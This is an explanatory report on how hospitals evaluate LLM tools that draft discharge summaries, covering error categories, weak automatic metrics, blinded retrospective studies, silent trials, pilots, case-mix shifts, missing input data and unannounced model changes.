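# Retrospective evaluation and post-deployment monitoring of clinical LLM summarisation tools

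## What is measured before and after a clinical summary tool goes live?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital chart for a patient. It holds physicians' and nurses' notes, orders, medication lists, laboratory results and imaging reports, and it grows daily during a stay. When the patient leaves, a physician condenses the stay into a discharge summary for whoever takes over the care. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) lists primary care physicians, nursing facility clinicians, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients among the summary's readers. The part that describes what happened between admission and discharge is called the hospital course summary.

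Federal rules in the United States also require hospitals to include a discharge summary in their records, with the outcome of the stay, where the patient goes next and the provisions for follow-up care (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2020). The person responsible for the care must authenticate what goes into the record. Writing a summary takes a physician 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026), and hospitals have started to use large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the first draft.

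### From chart to draft

The software first retrieves part of the record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford Medicine. The user picks the types of data and the time range, and the software loads the data into the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the record is too long, the software splits it into chunks. The model then receives a prompt, an instruction about what to write, and generates a draft. A physician edits and signs the draft.

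Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a tool that the EHR vendor Epic offered its customers from December 2023. The models of the time could not process all the notes from a hospital stay at once. So the tool summarised each note of more than 500 characters, merged the results into daily summaries, extracted the differences between one day and the next, and wrote the hospital course mostly from those differences. Errors can enter at any of these steps, and the final summaries frequently got the order of events wrong. Newer models have longer context windows and don't need this workaround, so the old tool's error rates are weak evidence of how its successor performs. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the model version, prompt, input data and settings that were tested.

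### One patient, four stages

Mrs. Keller, an invented 71-year-old patient, comes into hospital with pneumonia. On day two her kidney function worsens and the team stops lisinopril, her blood pressure drug. A CT scan rules out a blood clot in her lungs but shows a small nodule, and the radiologist recommends another scan in three months. On the morning of day five, just before she goes home, her physician tells her at the bedside to have a blood test in a week and to restart the lisinopril only if her kidneys have recovered. What the hospital can learn from her summary depends on what stage the tool has reached when she arrives.

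**Retrospective evaluation.** Mrs. Keller went home long ago, and her stay is one of a sample of old records. Her chart is complete, including notes filed late and the signed discharge summary, which the testers have to keep from the tool. Independent reviewers who never met her read the draft. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) is typical. In that study, 22 attending physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) rated narratives in 2024 for 100 hospital stays from 2019 to 2022, without knowing whether a physician or an LLM had written them. Reviewers can count errors, compare the draft with the physician's own text and estimate how dangerous each error might be, but nobody can observe what Mrs. Keller's physician would have done with the draft.

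Old records can also cause errors of their own. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, ran GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits at UCSF, using notes from which software had removed identifying details. Of the 48 hallucinations they categorised, the most common kind, with 15 cases, was GPT-4 filling in a passage that the software had blacked out. Live charts have no blacked-out passages, so this error should mostly disappear in practice, though others may replace it.

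**Silent run.** The tool now processes Mrs. Keller's chart every night while she is in hospital, but the draft goes to the evaluation team and her physician never sees it. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes this as integrating a system into the hospital's real operations without affecting patient care. The tool can use only the notes that exist when it runs. On the night before discharge, the draft can't include the plan for the blood test because the bedside conversation has not happened yet. The hospital can measure whether notes arrive in time and how often the software fails. If reviewers check the drafts, it can also measure error rates on current charts.

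*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) covers 75 silent evaluations, far more of which reported technical performance metrics than reported checking outputs against the clinical truth on site. Most silent trials have also tested software that classifies or predicts, whose output is easier to score than prose. They can still reveal problems that development testing missed. In *The silent trial* (2022), researchers ran a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants on incoming patients. Its AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50. They traced the drop to a different spread of ages, a different mix of left and right kidneys and a new image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

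**Pilot.** A small group of physicians receives the drafts. Mrs. Keller's physician opens hers on the morning of discharge, tidies the account of the pneumonia, adds the blood test and signs. This is the first stage at which the reader knows the patient and the text can change what happens to her. The hospital can now see how many drafts physicians use, how much they edit, how long they take, and which errors they report, but only for a few users, who are often keen. ChatEHR's chat interface started with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by the end of its pilot in June.

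In September 2025 Stanford opened the interface to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners). In routine use, all sorts of clinicians use a tool for all sorts of patients, and no second clinician checks most of its output. Monitoring therefore relies largely on samples, software logs and user feedback. Shah and colleagues sort what they track into system integrity (whether the software runs, and how fast), performance (whether the output is accurate) and impact (whether people use it, and whether anything improves). Users of a chat interface also write their own requests, and tests before launch can't cover all of them.

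After the tool goes live, evaluators can also study signed summaries and later events, such as a readmission, but linking one of those events to a sentence in a summary is difficult.

### Omission, inaccuracy, hallucination

The UCSF emergency study has a clear example of each of the three errors that evaluators usually count.

An omission is clinically relevant information in the record that the summary leaves out. One GPT-4 summary did not mention the concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol.

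An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record. Another summary listed a HINTS exam as positive when the note listed it as negative. The exam is a bedside check of eye movements that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient.

A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the record supports. In a third case, GPT-4 wrote that the patient would follow up with rheumatology and neurology, but the note did not include this follow-up.

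Omission is the most subjective of these categories, because somebody has to decide what was relevant. Most reviewers would presumably want Mrs. Keller's nodule in the summary, but they might well disagree about her potassium level on day three. Studies also differ in how they separate the other two categories. Williams and colleagues call a statement a hallucination only if the correct value is missing from the source. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that questions about hallucination in the wider literature often cover contradictions too. Differences in hallucination rates between studies may therefore partly reflect different definitions. Stanford's monitoring avoids this problem by counting both together as unsupported claims.

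More fundamentally, reviewers judge the summary against the patient's record, which may be incomplete. Suppose Mrs. Keller needs a blood test in a week, but her notes don't mention it. If the tool guesses that she needs the test, a reviewer who has only the notes would have to mark the statement as a hallucination, even though it is true. If the summary leaves the test out, the same reviewer finds no omission, even though her next physician needs to know about it.

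### Draft errors, signed errors and harm

If the draft leaves out the nodule, that is a draft error. If Mrs. Keller's physician remembers the scan and adds the nodule, the error ends there. If she signs without noticing, it becomes a signed error, part of the document that other clinicians rely on. Mrs. Keller may still be fine, because her family doctor might get the radiology report separately and order the follow-up scan. Harm occurs only if nobody follows up and the nodule turns out to be a cancer that grows in the meantime.

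Errors in drafts can fall while errors in signed documents rise. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and that physicians correct 80% of these but introduce 10 new errors while editing. That leaves 50 errors in the signed documents. The hospital then installs a better model that produces only 100 bad drafts per 1,000, but physicians have come to trust it and correct only half of them. If they again introduce 10 errors, the signed documents contain 60.

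There is some evidence that errors survive editing. Small and colleagues gave ten resident physicians 10 minutes to read each of 100 charts and 3 minutes to improve each text, without saying whether an LLM or a physician had written it. Senior hospital physicians then compared the edited pairs. In 200 comparisons, they judged the physician-written text freer of "confabulations" (hallucinations and other erroneous entries) in 52 and the LLM-written text in 19, and saw no difference in 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight. Subramanian and Rosner reasonably object that the residents didn't know the patients and had little time, which may have made subtle errors hard to catch. A physician who had treated the patient for five days might do better. The experiment is good evidence that editing leaves errors behind, but it doesn't show how often they remain in real signed documents.

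Harm is even harder to measure, so retrospective studies estimate it instead. In the emergency study, a senior physician scored every GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), using a scale adapted from one for actual harm. The worst error, scored 6, was a statement that a patient's vertigo was likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. No patient was at risk, because the summaries were never used in anyone's care. A potential harm score is a count of errors in the draft, weighted by severity, and does not show whether a physician would have caught them.

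### Why physicians rate the text

Physician reviewers are expensive, so an obvious alternative is to have a computer compare the draft with the summary that a physician wrote. The traditional measure, ROUGE, counts overlapping words. Suppose the physician wrote "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" about Mrs. Keller's scan. A draft that reads "evidence of pulmonary embolism" makes a dangerous error, but it contains four of the five words in the right order and scores 0.8 on recall, the share of the physician's words that the draft recovers. A draft that correctly reads "CT ruled out a clot in the lungs" has none of those words and scores zero.

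BERTScore is a later measure designed to recognise similar meaning in different wording. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and the program matches each word to its closest counterpart in the other text. Synonyms then count as similar, but so do many mistakes. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a test of such measures on medical reports, found that BERTScore tolerated harmless rewording but did not penalise clinically significant errors enough. ROUGE-L, a common variant of ROUGE, did poorly on both counts.

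Agreement with human judgement is correspondingly weak. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record Applications*, a systematic review, lists correlations for the correctness of clinical summaries of 0.16 for ROUGE-L and 0.18 for BERTScore, where 1 means that two measures rank the summaries identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) also found low correlations in 180 summaries of 30 records. A basic reason, they say, is that the reference is just one of many acceptable summaries.

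A physician-written discharge summary may not even be a fair target for a summarisation tool. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) broke 200 physician-written summaries into 33,522 facts and found support for only 18.8% of them in the notes from before discharge. Much of the rest may be things the physician decided or worked out at the end and first recorded in the summary, like Mrs. Keller's blood test. A tool that reproduced every supported fact would still recover less than a fifth of the reference. Worse, ROUGE-L tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones. The 18.8% is probably an underestimate, since a language model did the checking and accepted only direct and complete support, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the physician's summary to be a good standard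 for scoring a tool.

A physician with the chart open can judge a summary without a reference answer. She can see that "ruled out a clot" is right, and that omitting a nodule matters more than omitting a potassium level. This is why human ratings became the standard for judging other evaluation methods, including the newer one of having one LLM grade another. But Croxford and colleagues note that reviewers need training and time, interpret instructions differently, and are too few for frequent checks. So hospitals tend to collect ratings once, before launch, on a modest sample of old charts.

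The published evidence has the same slant. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies. Two of the studies tested the tool on data from outside the institutions or populations used to develop it, and one analysed the risks to patient safety. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a summary tool will often have little more than retrospective ratings to go on, and will have to judge what good scores on past records imply about future patients.

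## What have tests on past patient records found?

In blinded tests on past records, physicians have usually rated LLM summaries about as highly as those written by other physicians, and in two 2026 studies they rated the LLM summaries higher. But in one study, despite equal average ratings, the LLM summaries contained more errors than the physicians' did. In another, a few LLM summaries were so poor that neither rater would trust them.

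### Equal ratings, more errors

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a UCSF study, started with 145,501 hospital stays. The researchers kept stays of three to six days, partly so that reviewers could read all the notes. They excluded patients who died or moved between specialties, and charts too long for the model they had planned to use. That left 6,189 stays, from which they picked 100 at random. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a narrative of each stay from its notes. Eight of the 22 reviewers worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where physicians receive discharge summaries.

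The reviewers rated the overall quality of the LLM narratives 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' narratives 3.77, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the LLM's text more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. But when the hospital physicians among them checked the narratives against the notes, they found an average of 2.91 errors in each LLM narrative and 1.82 in each physician's. Omissions accounted for most of this difference (1.75 against 0.86). Hallucinations were about equally common (0.23 against 0.31), perhaps because physicians added true details they knew but hadn't recorded in the notes.

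Individual errors by the LLM and by physicians were about equally harmful, with average harm scores of 1.35 and 1.34 out of 7. But the LLM made more errors, and reviewers scored its narratives as more harmful overall (0.84 against 0.36). Both overall scores are below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience. One of the 100 LLM narratives scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or higher, and none of the physicians' narratives did. That result is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 5%, so a hospital can't use the study to predict how often a draft will be dangerous.

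Omissions are also hard for a physician to catch when checking a draft, because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

### One in three without an error

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 the seemingly easier task of summarising a single emergency note, typically about 800 words long, for a patient who went home afterwards. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the note and found no errors in 33 of the 100 summaries. Of the rest, 47 left out something relevant, 42 contained a hallucination and 10 contained an inaccuracy. Some had more than one of these problems.

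The residents counted minor errors too, such as leaving out a heart murmur, and the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. The study had no physician-written summaries for comparison. The physicians' discharge narratives in the UCSF study averaged almost two errors each, so a low share of perfect summaries does not by itself show that GPT-4 did worse than a person would have.

Only three errors scored 4 or higher. Two were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another left out a patient's eye pressure. The third was the false stroke diagnosis in the patient with migraine, which GPT-4 wrote to fill a blacked-out passage. Using old records probably made the tool look worse in this test.

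### Two studies in which the LLM did better

Emergency physicians often open their notes with a "one-liner", a sentence that gives the patient's age, relevant history and reason for coming in. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one-liners for 99 past visits at UCSF. The model received the patient's complaint and three one-liners that physicians had written for similar cases, and it chose from up to seven notes from the last hospital admission. In early tests without the example one-liners, GPT-4o presented old conditions as new complaints and old test results as current ones. Adding the examples made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

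Twenty-one emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's sentence with the physician's original, without knowing which was which. They scored GPT-4o higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). When asked which they preferred, however, they chose GPT-4o's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 57% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 67%, so the true rate could easily be 50%.

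The accuracy scores are probably biased towards GPT-4o. The original physician had met the patient, but the raters had only the same old notes that GPT-4o had to choose from. If the physician included something true that the patient had said at the bedside, the raters could mistake it for an unsupported claim. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 evaluations in which the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the one GPT-4o received, but they acknowledge that the problem remains and call their results likely upper bounds.

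The second study, from Imperial College London, is much larger and appeared in JAMA Network Open in November 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that it covered 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini, from five hospitals. Twelve doctors rated the summaries without knowing which were which. According to Imperial College London, the doctors would have approved 92% of the LLM summaries with at most minor changes, but only 70% of the clinicians' summaries. The LLM summaries also scored lower for potential harm, though 26% of them scored 3 or higher for harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45% of the clinicians' summaries.

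The LLM clearly outperformed doctors in London but only matched them at UCSF, probably partly because the London doctors' summaries were weaker. Doctors would have declined to sign three in ten of the summaries their colleagues wrote. Developing the prompt with clinicians may also have helped the London team. In addition, the raters checked the summaries against the record, so they may have marked clinicians down for including things they knew but hadn't written down. Dua and colleagues' fact check suggests that clinicians include a lot of such information. Whether an LLM outperforms doctors in these tests therefore depends on which doctors wrote the summaries and what the raters checked them against.

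### One week in Groningen

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a commercially available product at the University Medical Centre Groningen, a Dutch hospital with about 1,300 beds. The product was Epic's tool for drafting hospital courses, which by then ran on GPT-4o. Epic had chosen the model and written the prompt, and the research team could change neither. The tool generated a summary in Dutch from the notes of a patient's stay. Its input included laboratory results and scans only if they were mentioned in a note.

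The hospital discharged 1,065 patients from 14 to 20 April 2025. Only 300 of them had a finalised discharge letter from a physician, which the researchers needed for comparison with the LLM's version. They excluded eight of these cases because one letter was not in Dutch, one didn't come from a discharge, and the tool failed to produce a summary for six. This left 292 pairs, or 27% of the week's discharges.

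The team could not compare the other 73% with the cases it kept, so nobody knows how they differ. The sample was easier than the hospital's normal work if physicians finish the letters for simple stays first, or it mostly reflects certain departments if those are quicker with their paperwork. It makes sense to leave the six failures out of a quality rating, since there is no text to rate, but a physician waiting for a draft would count them.

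Eight clinicians, four of them with less than five years' experience, rated the discharge summaries. Two clinicians independently read each pair, in random order and without knowing who or what had written each version. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5 each, for a total of 3 to 15. They also answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

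| | LLM summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median) | 14 | 14 |
| Both raters trust it | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One rater trusts it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither rater trusts it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

The totals are equal because the LLM's summaries scored lower on completeness by about as much as they scored higher on conciseness. Adding up the scores treats the two as equally important, which seems wrong for a discharge summary, since a missing follow-up plan may mean the patient gets no follow-up, while a wordy letter takes the family doctor only an extra minute to read. The LLM's summaries also varied much less in length. They averaged 124 words and none was longer than 176, which is probably too short for some hospital stays. The physicians'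 letters averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966.

The raters did not have the patients' records, which makes the correctness score hard to interpret. If the LLM writes that Mrs. Keller needs another scan in six months and her physician's letter gives three months, a rater who sees both can tell that one is wrong, but not which. If the LLM invents a plausible detail that the physician's letter doesn't cover, the rater can't tell that it is invented. Mehri and colleagues defend the design on the grounds that a family doctor doesn't have the records either, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out how a letter reads to its recipient.

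For the same reason, the Groningen raters' report of no hallucinations is weak evidence that there were none. Reviewers at UCSF, who had the notes, found 0.23 hallucinations per LLM narrative. At that rate, the 292 Groningen summaries would contain about 67. GPT-4o, used in Groningen, may well have hallucinated less than GPT-4 Turbo, used at UCSF, but the Groningen study could not have shown this.

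### Nine summaries that nobody trusted

A median depends only on the middle of the ranking, so it would still have been 14 if the researchers had given the worst 100 of the 292 LLM summaries the lowest possible total. A change that large would have affected their statistical test, but nine bad summaries among 292 barely change its result.

Those nine summaries matter more to a hospital than the median does. If the tool had written summaries for all 1,065 patients that week, and the other patients were similar, about 33 summaries would have been so poor that both raters distrusted them. Mehri and colleagues also examined the 20 LLM summaries (6.8%) with a completeness score of 2 or less. Ten had gaps in the account of the stay, and nine had gaps in the management plan. A physician who has read a hundred good drafts may not be looking for gaps like these.

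Style may explain some of the distrust. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians usually recognised which summaries an LLM had written, so blinding may have done little to hide their source. But those clinicians trusted the LLM summaries about as much as the others, which makes prejudice a less convincing explanation for the gap in Groningen.

### What the design can and cannot settle

Blinding, pairing and double rating each remove a particular source of error, and Groningen used all three.

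Raters who know that a machine wrote a text may look harder for mistakes or be too impressed by it. Blinding prevents this unless the style reveals the source. But in practice, physicians know where a draft came from and may check it more or less carefully as a result, an effect that blinded tests don't measure.

When both summaries in a pair describe the same patient, neither side can be favoured by having easier cases. The larger Imperial study compared summaries of different patients, so it had to rely on the two groups of about 650 being alike. A paired comparison can still be unfair if the two texts draw on different information. Golchini and colleagues also paired their one-liners, but the physicians lost points because they knew things that weren't in the notes.

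Having two people rate each summary shows how much the verdict depends on the rater. Mehri and colleagues report high agreement on total scores (0.87 for the LLM summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but most scores were close to the maximum, and two people who both give nearly everything a 5 will agree most of the time. The answers about trust are more informative. At least one rater distrusted 43 of the LLM summaries, but both distrusted only nine of these. The one-liner study had a single rater per case, so it could not detect such disagreements, though Golchini and colleagues did find that some of their physicians were much stricter than others. Each physician scored both sentences in a pair, so differences in strictness mostly cancel out in the comparison, but an odd judgement about a particular case does not.

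None of these precautions can make up for knowledge that raters lack, so two careful, blinded physicians who don't have the patient's record will both miss the same invented detail.

### Real records or real use?

According to its abstract, the Groningen study demonstrates "real-world feasibility" of automated LLM use in clinical workflows. The use described in the methods section was more modest, because the hospital had installed the tool in its EHR but switched it on only for the study, and no clinician had used it before.

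Mehri and colleagues include a table comparing their study set-up with the later live version. Both versions run inside the EHR and generate the text automatically. In the study, editing was disabled and raters judged each summary as the tool had written it. In live use, the summary is a draft that clinicians must review and edit, and the physician decides what the final document contains. Evaluation therefore shifts from the quality of the raw text to the quality of the finished document, the effect on workflow and the tool's ease of use.

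The team had a good reason to test the raw text first, since physicians edit in different ways and their edits would have obscured what the model itself could do. But the paper also presents it as important that the summaries required no editing by physicians. The lack of editing was part of the set-up rather than a finding, because nobody could edit the summaries and nobody had to send one to a family doctor.

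The other Imperial College study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), tested a model on the records of 52 past patients in a secure research environment. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not implement anything in patient care. Software had removed names and dates from the records, and without dates the model struggled to put events in order. Resident physicians had picked the cases by hand from patients they had treated themselves, and residents also helped write the prompt and rated the results.

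Forty-three of the 52 cases were used to develop the prompt, leaving nine for the final test. The residents would have signed three of the nine summaries unchanged and five with minor changes, and they rejected one. The published figure is 89% positive, but the confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from 2% to 43%. For three of the nine cases, the residents noted that they would have needed to ask the treating team because the notes lacked enough information.

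The improvement during development is also hard to interpret. The share of summaries that residents would not sign fell from 47% to 18% between the first and second versions of the prompt. But residents could answer only yes or no when they reviewed the first version, and could also choose "yes, with minor changes" for the second. Some of the drop may have come from the added option rather than from better summaries.

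The study used real records but did not test the tool in clinical use. Using real records is still a strength, because many earlier studies used invented cases or public datasets, and real notes are longer and messier. The discussion section describes use in a real clinical setting as something for the future. So does an entry in the research register of HDR UK, the British health data institute, which calls Imperial's project on ChatGPT discharge summaries an initial step. Imperial's web page on the larger study has the same ambiguity, describing a test "in a real clinical setting" and then naming use in practice as the next step.

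Tests on stored records are often labelled "real-world". *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) has "Real-World Data" in its subtitle, but its test of summaries for health professionals used 40 stored discharge letters. Similar wording sometimes does refer to use in a working hospital. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 28 physicians tried for a month and that 1,028 people then used across a hospital. The quickest way to tell the difference is to check in the methods section whether a treating clinician saw the output before the patient left.

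### The models are old

| Study | Model and release | Patients' visits or stays | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, versions of June 2023 | 2012–2023 | June 2025 |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 2019–2022 | July 2025 |
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
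| Goldsmith and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | April–December 2023 | July 2026 |
| Golchini and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 | March 2022–March 2024 | July 2026 |
| Larger Imperial study, as reported by Yesil | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | September 2022–September 2023 | November 2026 |

Every model in the table was about two years old or more when the results appeared, and by December 2026 all of them are several generations behind. The live Stanford pilot discussed in later sections used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The error rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are too dated to estimate those of a tool a hospital installs today, so they aren't a sound basis for approving or rejecting one.

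Newer models very likely make fewer errors, but not necessarily fewer of every kind. Williams and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on the same 100 emergency notes. Inaccuracies appeared in 36% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries and 10% of GPT-4's, hallucinations in 64% and 42%, and omissions in 50% and 47%. A better model can copy a blood pressure correctly and still leave out something the physician thinks the next doctor needs to know.

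## Why might a tool perform differently in routine use?

A tool's average score depends on which patients it handles and how well it summarises the records of each kind of patient. Both can change when a hospital goes from testing the tool on old records to using it in daily care. The patients may have longer and more complicated stays. The tool may receive an incomplete chart or an unusual request, or run on a different model, and the physician who checks its draft may be in a hurry.

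### Harder patients than in the test

A tool's case mix, meaning the range of patients and records it handles, is often easier in retrospective tests than in routine use because researchers leave out charts that are hard to process or slow to review. The UCSF discharge study used stays of three to six days. Small and colleagues used stays of four to eight days, partly to avoid exceeding the model's context window. The Groningen comparison was limited to patients with a finished discharge letter. In routine use, a tool also has to summarise records like those of a patient who spent five weeks in hospital, two of them in intensive care.

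Performance also differs between departments. In Mehri and colleagues' study, correctness scores for the LLM summaries spread from 2 to 5 in neurology, but only from 4.5 to 5 in orthopaedics. Each department contributed fewer than 30 summaries, so these figures are rough. Still, a hospital that starts with orthopaedics and then adds neurology should expect more bad drafts, even if the tool stays the same.

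Pilots can be unrepresentative in the same way. *MedAgentBrief*, a report on the Stanford pilot of a hospital course tool, lists lower patient acuity (less severe illness) as a limitation. Changes in case mix therefore usually make results worse from test to pilot, and again from pilot to general use.

### How much does case mix explain?

If a hospital has quality scores from before and after launch, it can split the difference into two parts. Sort the patients into types, such as short and long stays. For each type, let p be its share of all patients and q the average quality of its summaries. Then, summing over the types:

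live quality − offline quality = Σ (p_live − p_off) · q_off + Σ p_live · (q_live − q_off)

The first sum is the effect of case mix, and the second is the effect of changes within each type. The following example uses invented numbers and defines quality as the share of drafts without a serious error.

| | Share offline | Quality offline | Share live | Quality live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stays | 80% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.92 |
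| Long stays | 20% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.70 |
| All stays | 100% | 0.886 | 100% | 0.81 |

Quality has fallen by 0.076. The change in case mix accounts for 0.051 of the fall, since (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.92 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.75 = −0.051. The rest comes from long stays, where quality fell from 0.75 to 0.70. Long stays now make up half of cases, so this drop changes overall quality by 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.025.

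The score drops by 0.051 because the hospital has a larger share of long stays than the test did, and this can happen even if nothing is broken. The hospital could have predicted the drop from 0.886 to 0.835 before launch by applying the test's scores to its own mix of patients. It can accept the lower score, work on the tool's handling of long stays, or not use the tool for them. The other 0.025 of the drop needs investigating, because long stays now get worse summaries than similar stays got in the test. Perhaps notes are arriving late or the vendor has changed the model.

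The split depends partly on a convention. If the hospital weights the case mix part by live quality and the other part by offline shares, the same fall divides into 0.066 and 0.010, so the hospital should choose a version before it sees the results. The types also need to be narrow enough, because if "long" meant eight days in the test and means twenty days now, a change in case mix will look like a fault in the tool. If the test left a type out altogether, q_off doesn't exist for it. For example, reweighting the UCSF study can't show how GPT-4 Turbo would have handled a five-week stay.

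The other causes mostly affect the second part.

### Notes that nobody has signed yet

A retrospective test normally gives the tool the whole chart. In the Stanford pilot, the tool ran at midnight and read only signed physician notes, so it missed unsigned notes and everything from the day of discharge. According to *MedAgentBrief*, physicians who gave feedback on 100 drafts reported omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%. Missing notes would produce more omissions than hallucinations, though LLMs also omit information when they have the full chart.

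A draft can also be wrong because it was generated too early. Williams and colleagues found two summaries in which GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. In one, it listed pending laboratory tests and psychiatric recommendations, although the note later said that the patient was safe for discharge. GPT-4 had the final plan in that test, but in routine use the interim plan may be the only one in the chart when the draft is generated. Even a perfect model would then report the interim plan, and a reviewer who read the completed chart a week later would count it as an inaccuracy.

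Testers can avoid much of this problem by cutting off each old chart at the hour when the tool would have run. In their slides *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Liao and Chen similarly recommend specifying which inputs are available at the time of the decision. Skipping this step will make the tool look better than it will be in practice.

### Data that never arrives

A summarisation tool relies on other software to fetch the patient's data, and that software sometimes fails. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for a summary system, gives the example of an unavailable allergy list. If the summary leaves allergies out, the reader may conclude that the patient has none. The design therefore calls for a message that the allergy data could not be loaded.

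Failures like this happen in working systems. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that answers requests about a patient's chart and cites its sources. They found that retrieval could fail partway through a task and leave an answer without evidence. Such failures almost always make the output worse, and they are hard to spot because the text can still read smoothly. Shah and colleagues explain that Stanford looks for these failures in its automated tasks by periodically re-extracting some test patients' records and comparing them with the original data.

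Other data is missing by design, as in Groningen, where the tool received test results only through the notes. This matters little in departments where physicians copy results into their notes, but much more where they don't, so the same tool can perform differently in two departments of the same hospital.

The people who run a tool may also change how much of a patient's record it receives. Duke let Scout's users search the entire record until it phased out that option between May and July 2026 and replaced it with a two-year window. In May, 31.7% of tasks still used the whole record. A drug reaction from five years ago now reaches the model only if a document from the past two years mentions it. But a shorter input contains less clutter and may be easier to summarise. The randomised trial of Scout's accuracy ended in December 2025, before the change, so it can't show which effect is larger.

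### Requests that nobody tested

Users of a chat tool make far more kinds of request than testing covers. Stanford chose ChatEHR's standing instructions by having a physician score the answers to five questions about each of ten patients. In the 12 weeks after launch, users generated 23,633 responses, and Shah and colleagues sorted the requests into 849 kinds of medical task. At Duke, Yeh and colleagues counted 46,485 distinct prompts in 80,465 tasks.

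A tool's performance may depend on how users word the same request. ChatEHR users gave a thumbs up to 67.3% of the responses they rated when they asked for a summary of a patient's clinical history, and to 77.3% when they phrased the request as a question, such as "What is this patient's medical history?" But only about 5% of users left feedback, and those who asked questions may have had simpler patients or needs, so this is only weak evidence that wording matters.

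Users can also choose the wrong data for the tool to summarise. If a physician loads only the last month of a patient's chart, a nodule from last year's scan will be missing from the summary, however good the model is.

When users write their own prompts, quality is probably lower at first than in a test where experts wrote them. Training and ready-made prompts should narrow the gap. Duke's users had saved 752 tasks for reuse by August 2026. Saved prompts also give evaluators something fixed to test.

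### One product, several models

A tool can change while keeping the same product name. The version of Epic's hospital course tool that Small and colleagues used for hospital stays from December 2023 ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the version used in Groningen in April 2025 ran on GPT-4o. After the first study, Epic and the hospital added citations that link facts in the draft to the notes. Each change produces a new configuration (model version, prompt, input data and settings), so older test results are a less reliable guide to its performance.

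Hospitals knew about those changes, but a provider can also update a model without announcing it. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* calls the resulting changes in the model's behaviour "service drift", which can affect even a task that never changes. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* points out that local teams see the model's inputs and outputs but cannot reliably detect a silent change of version.

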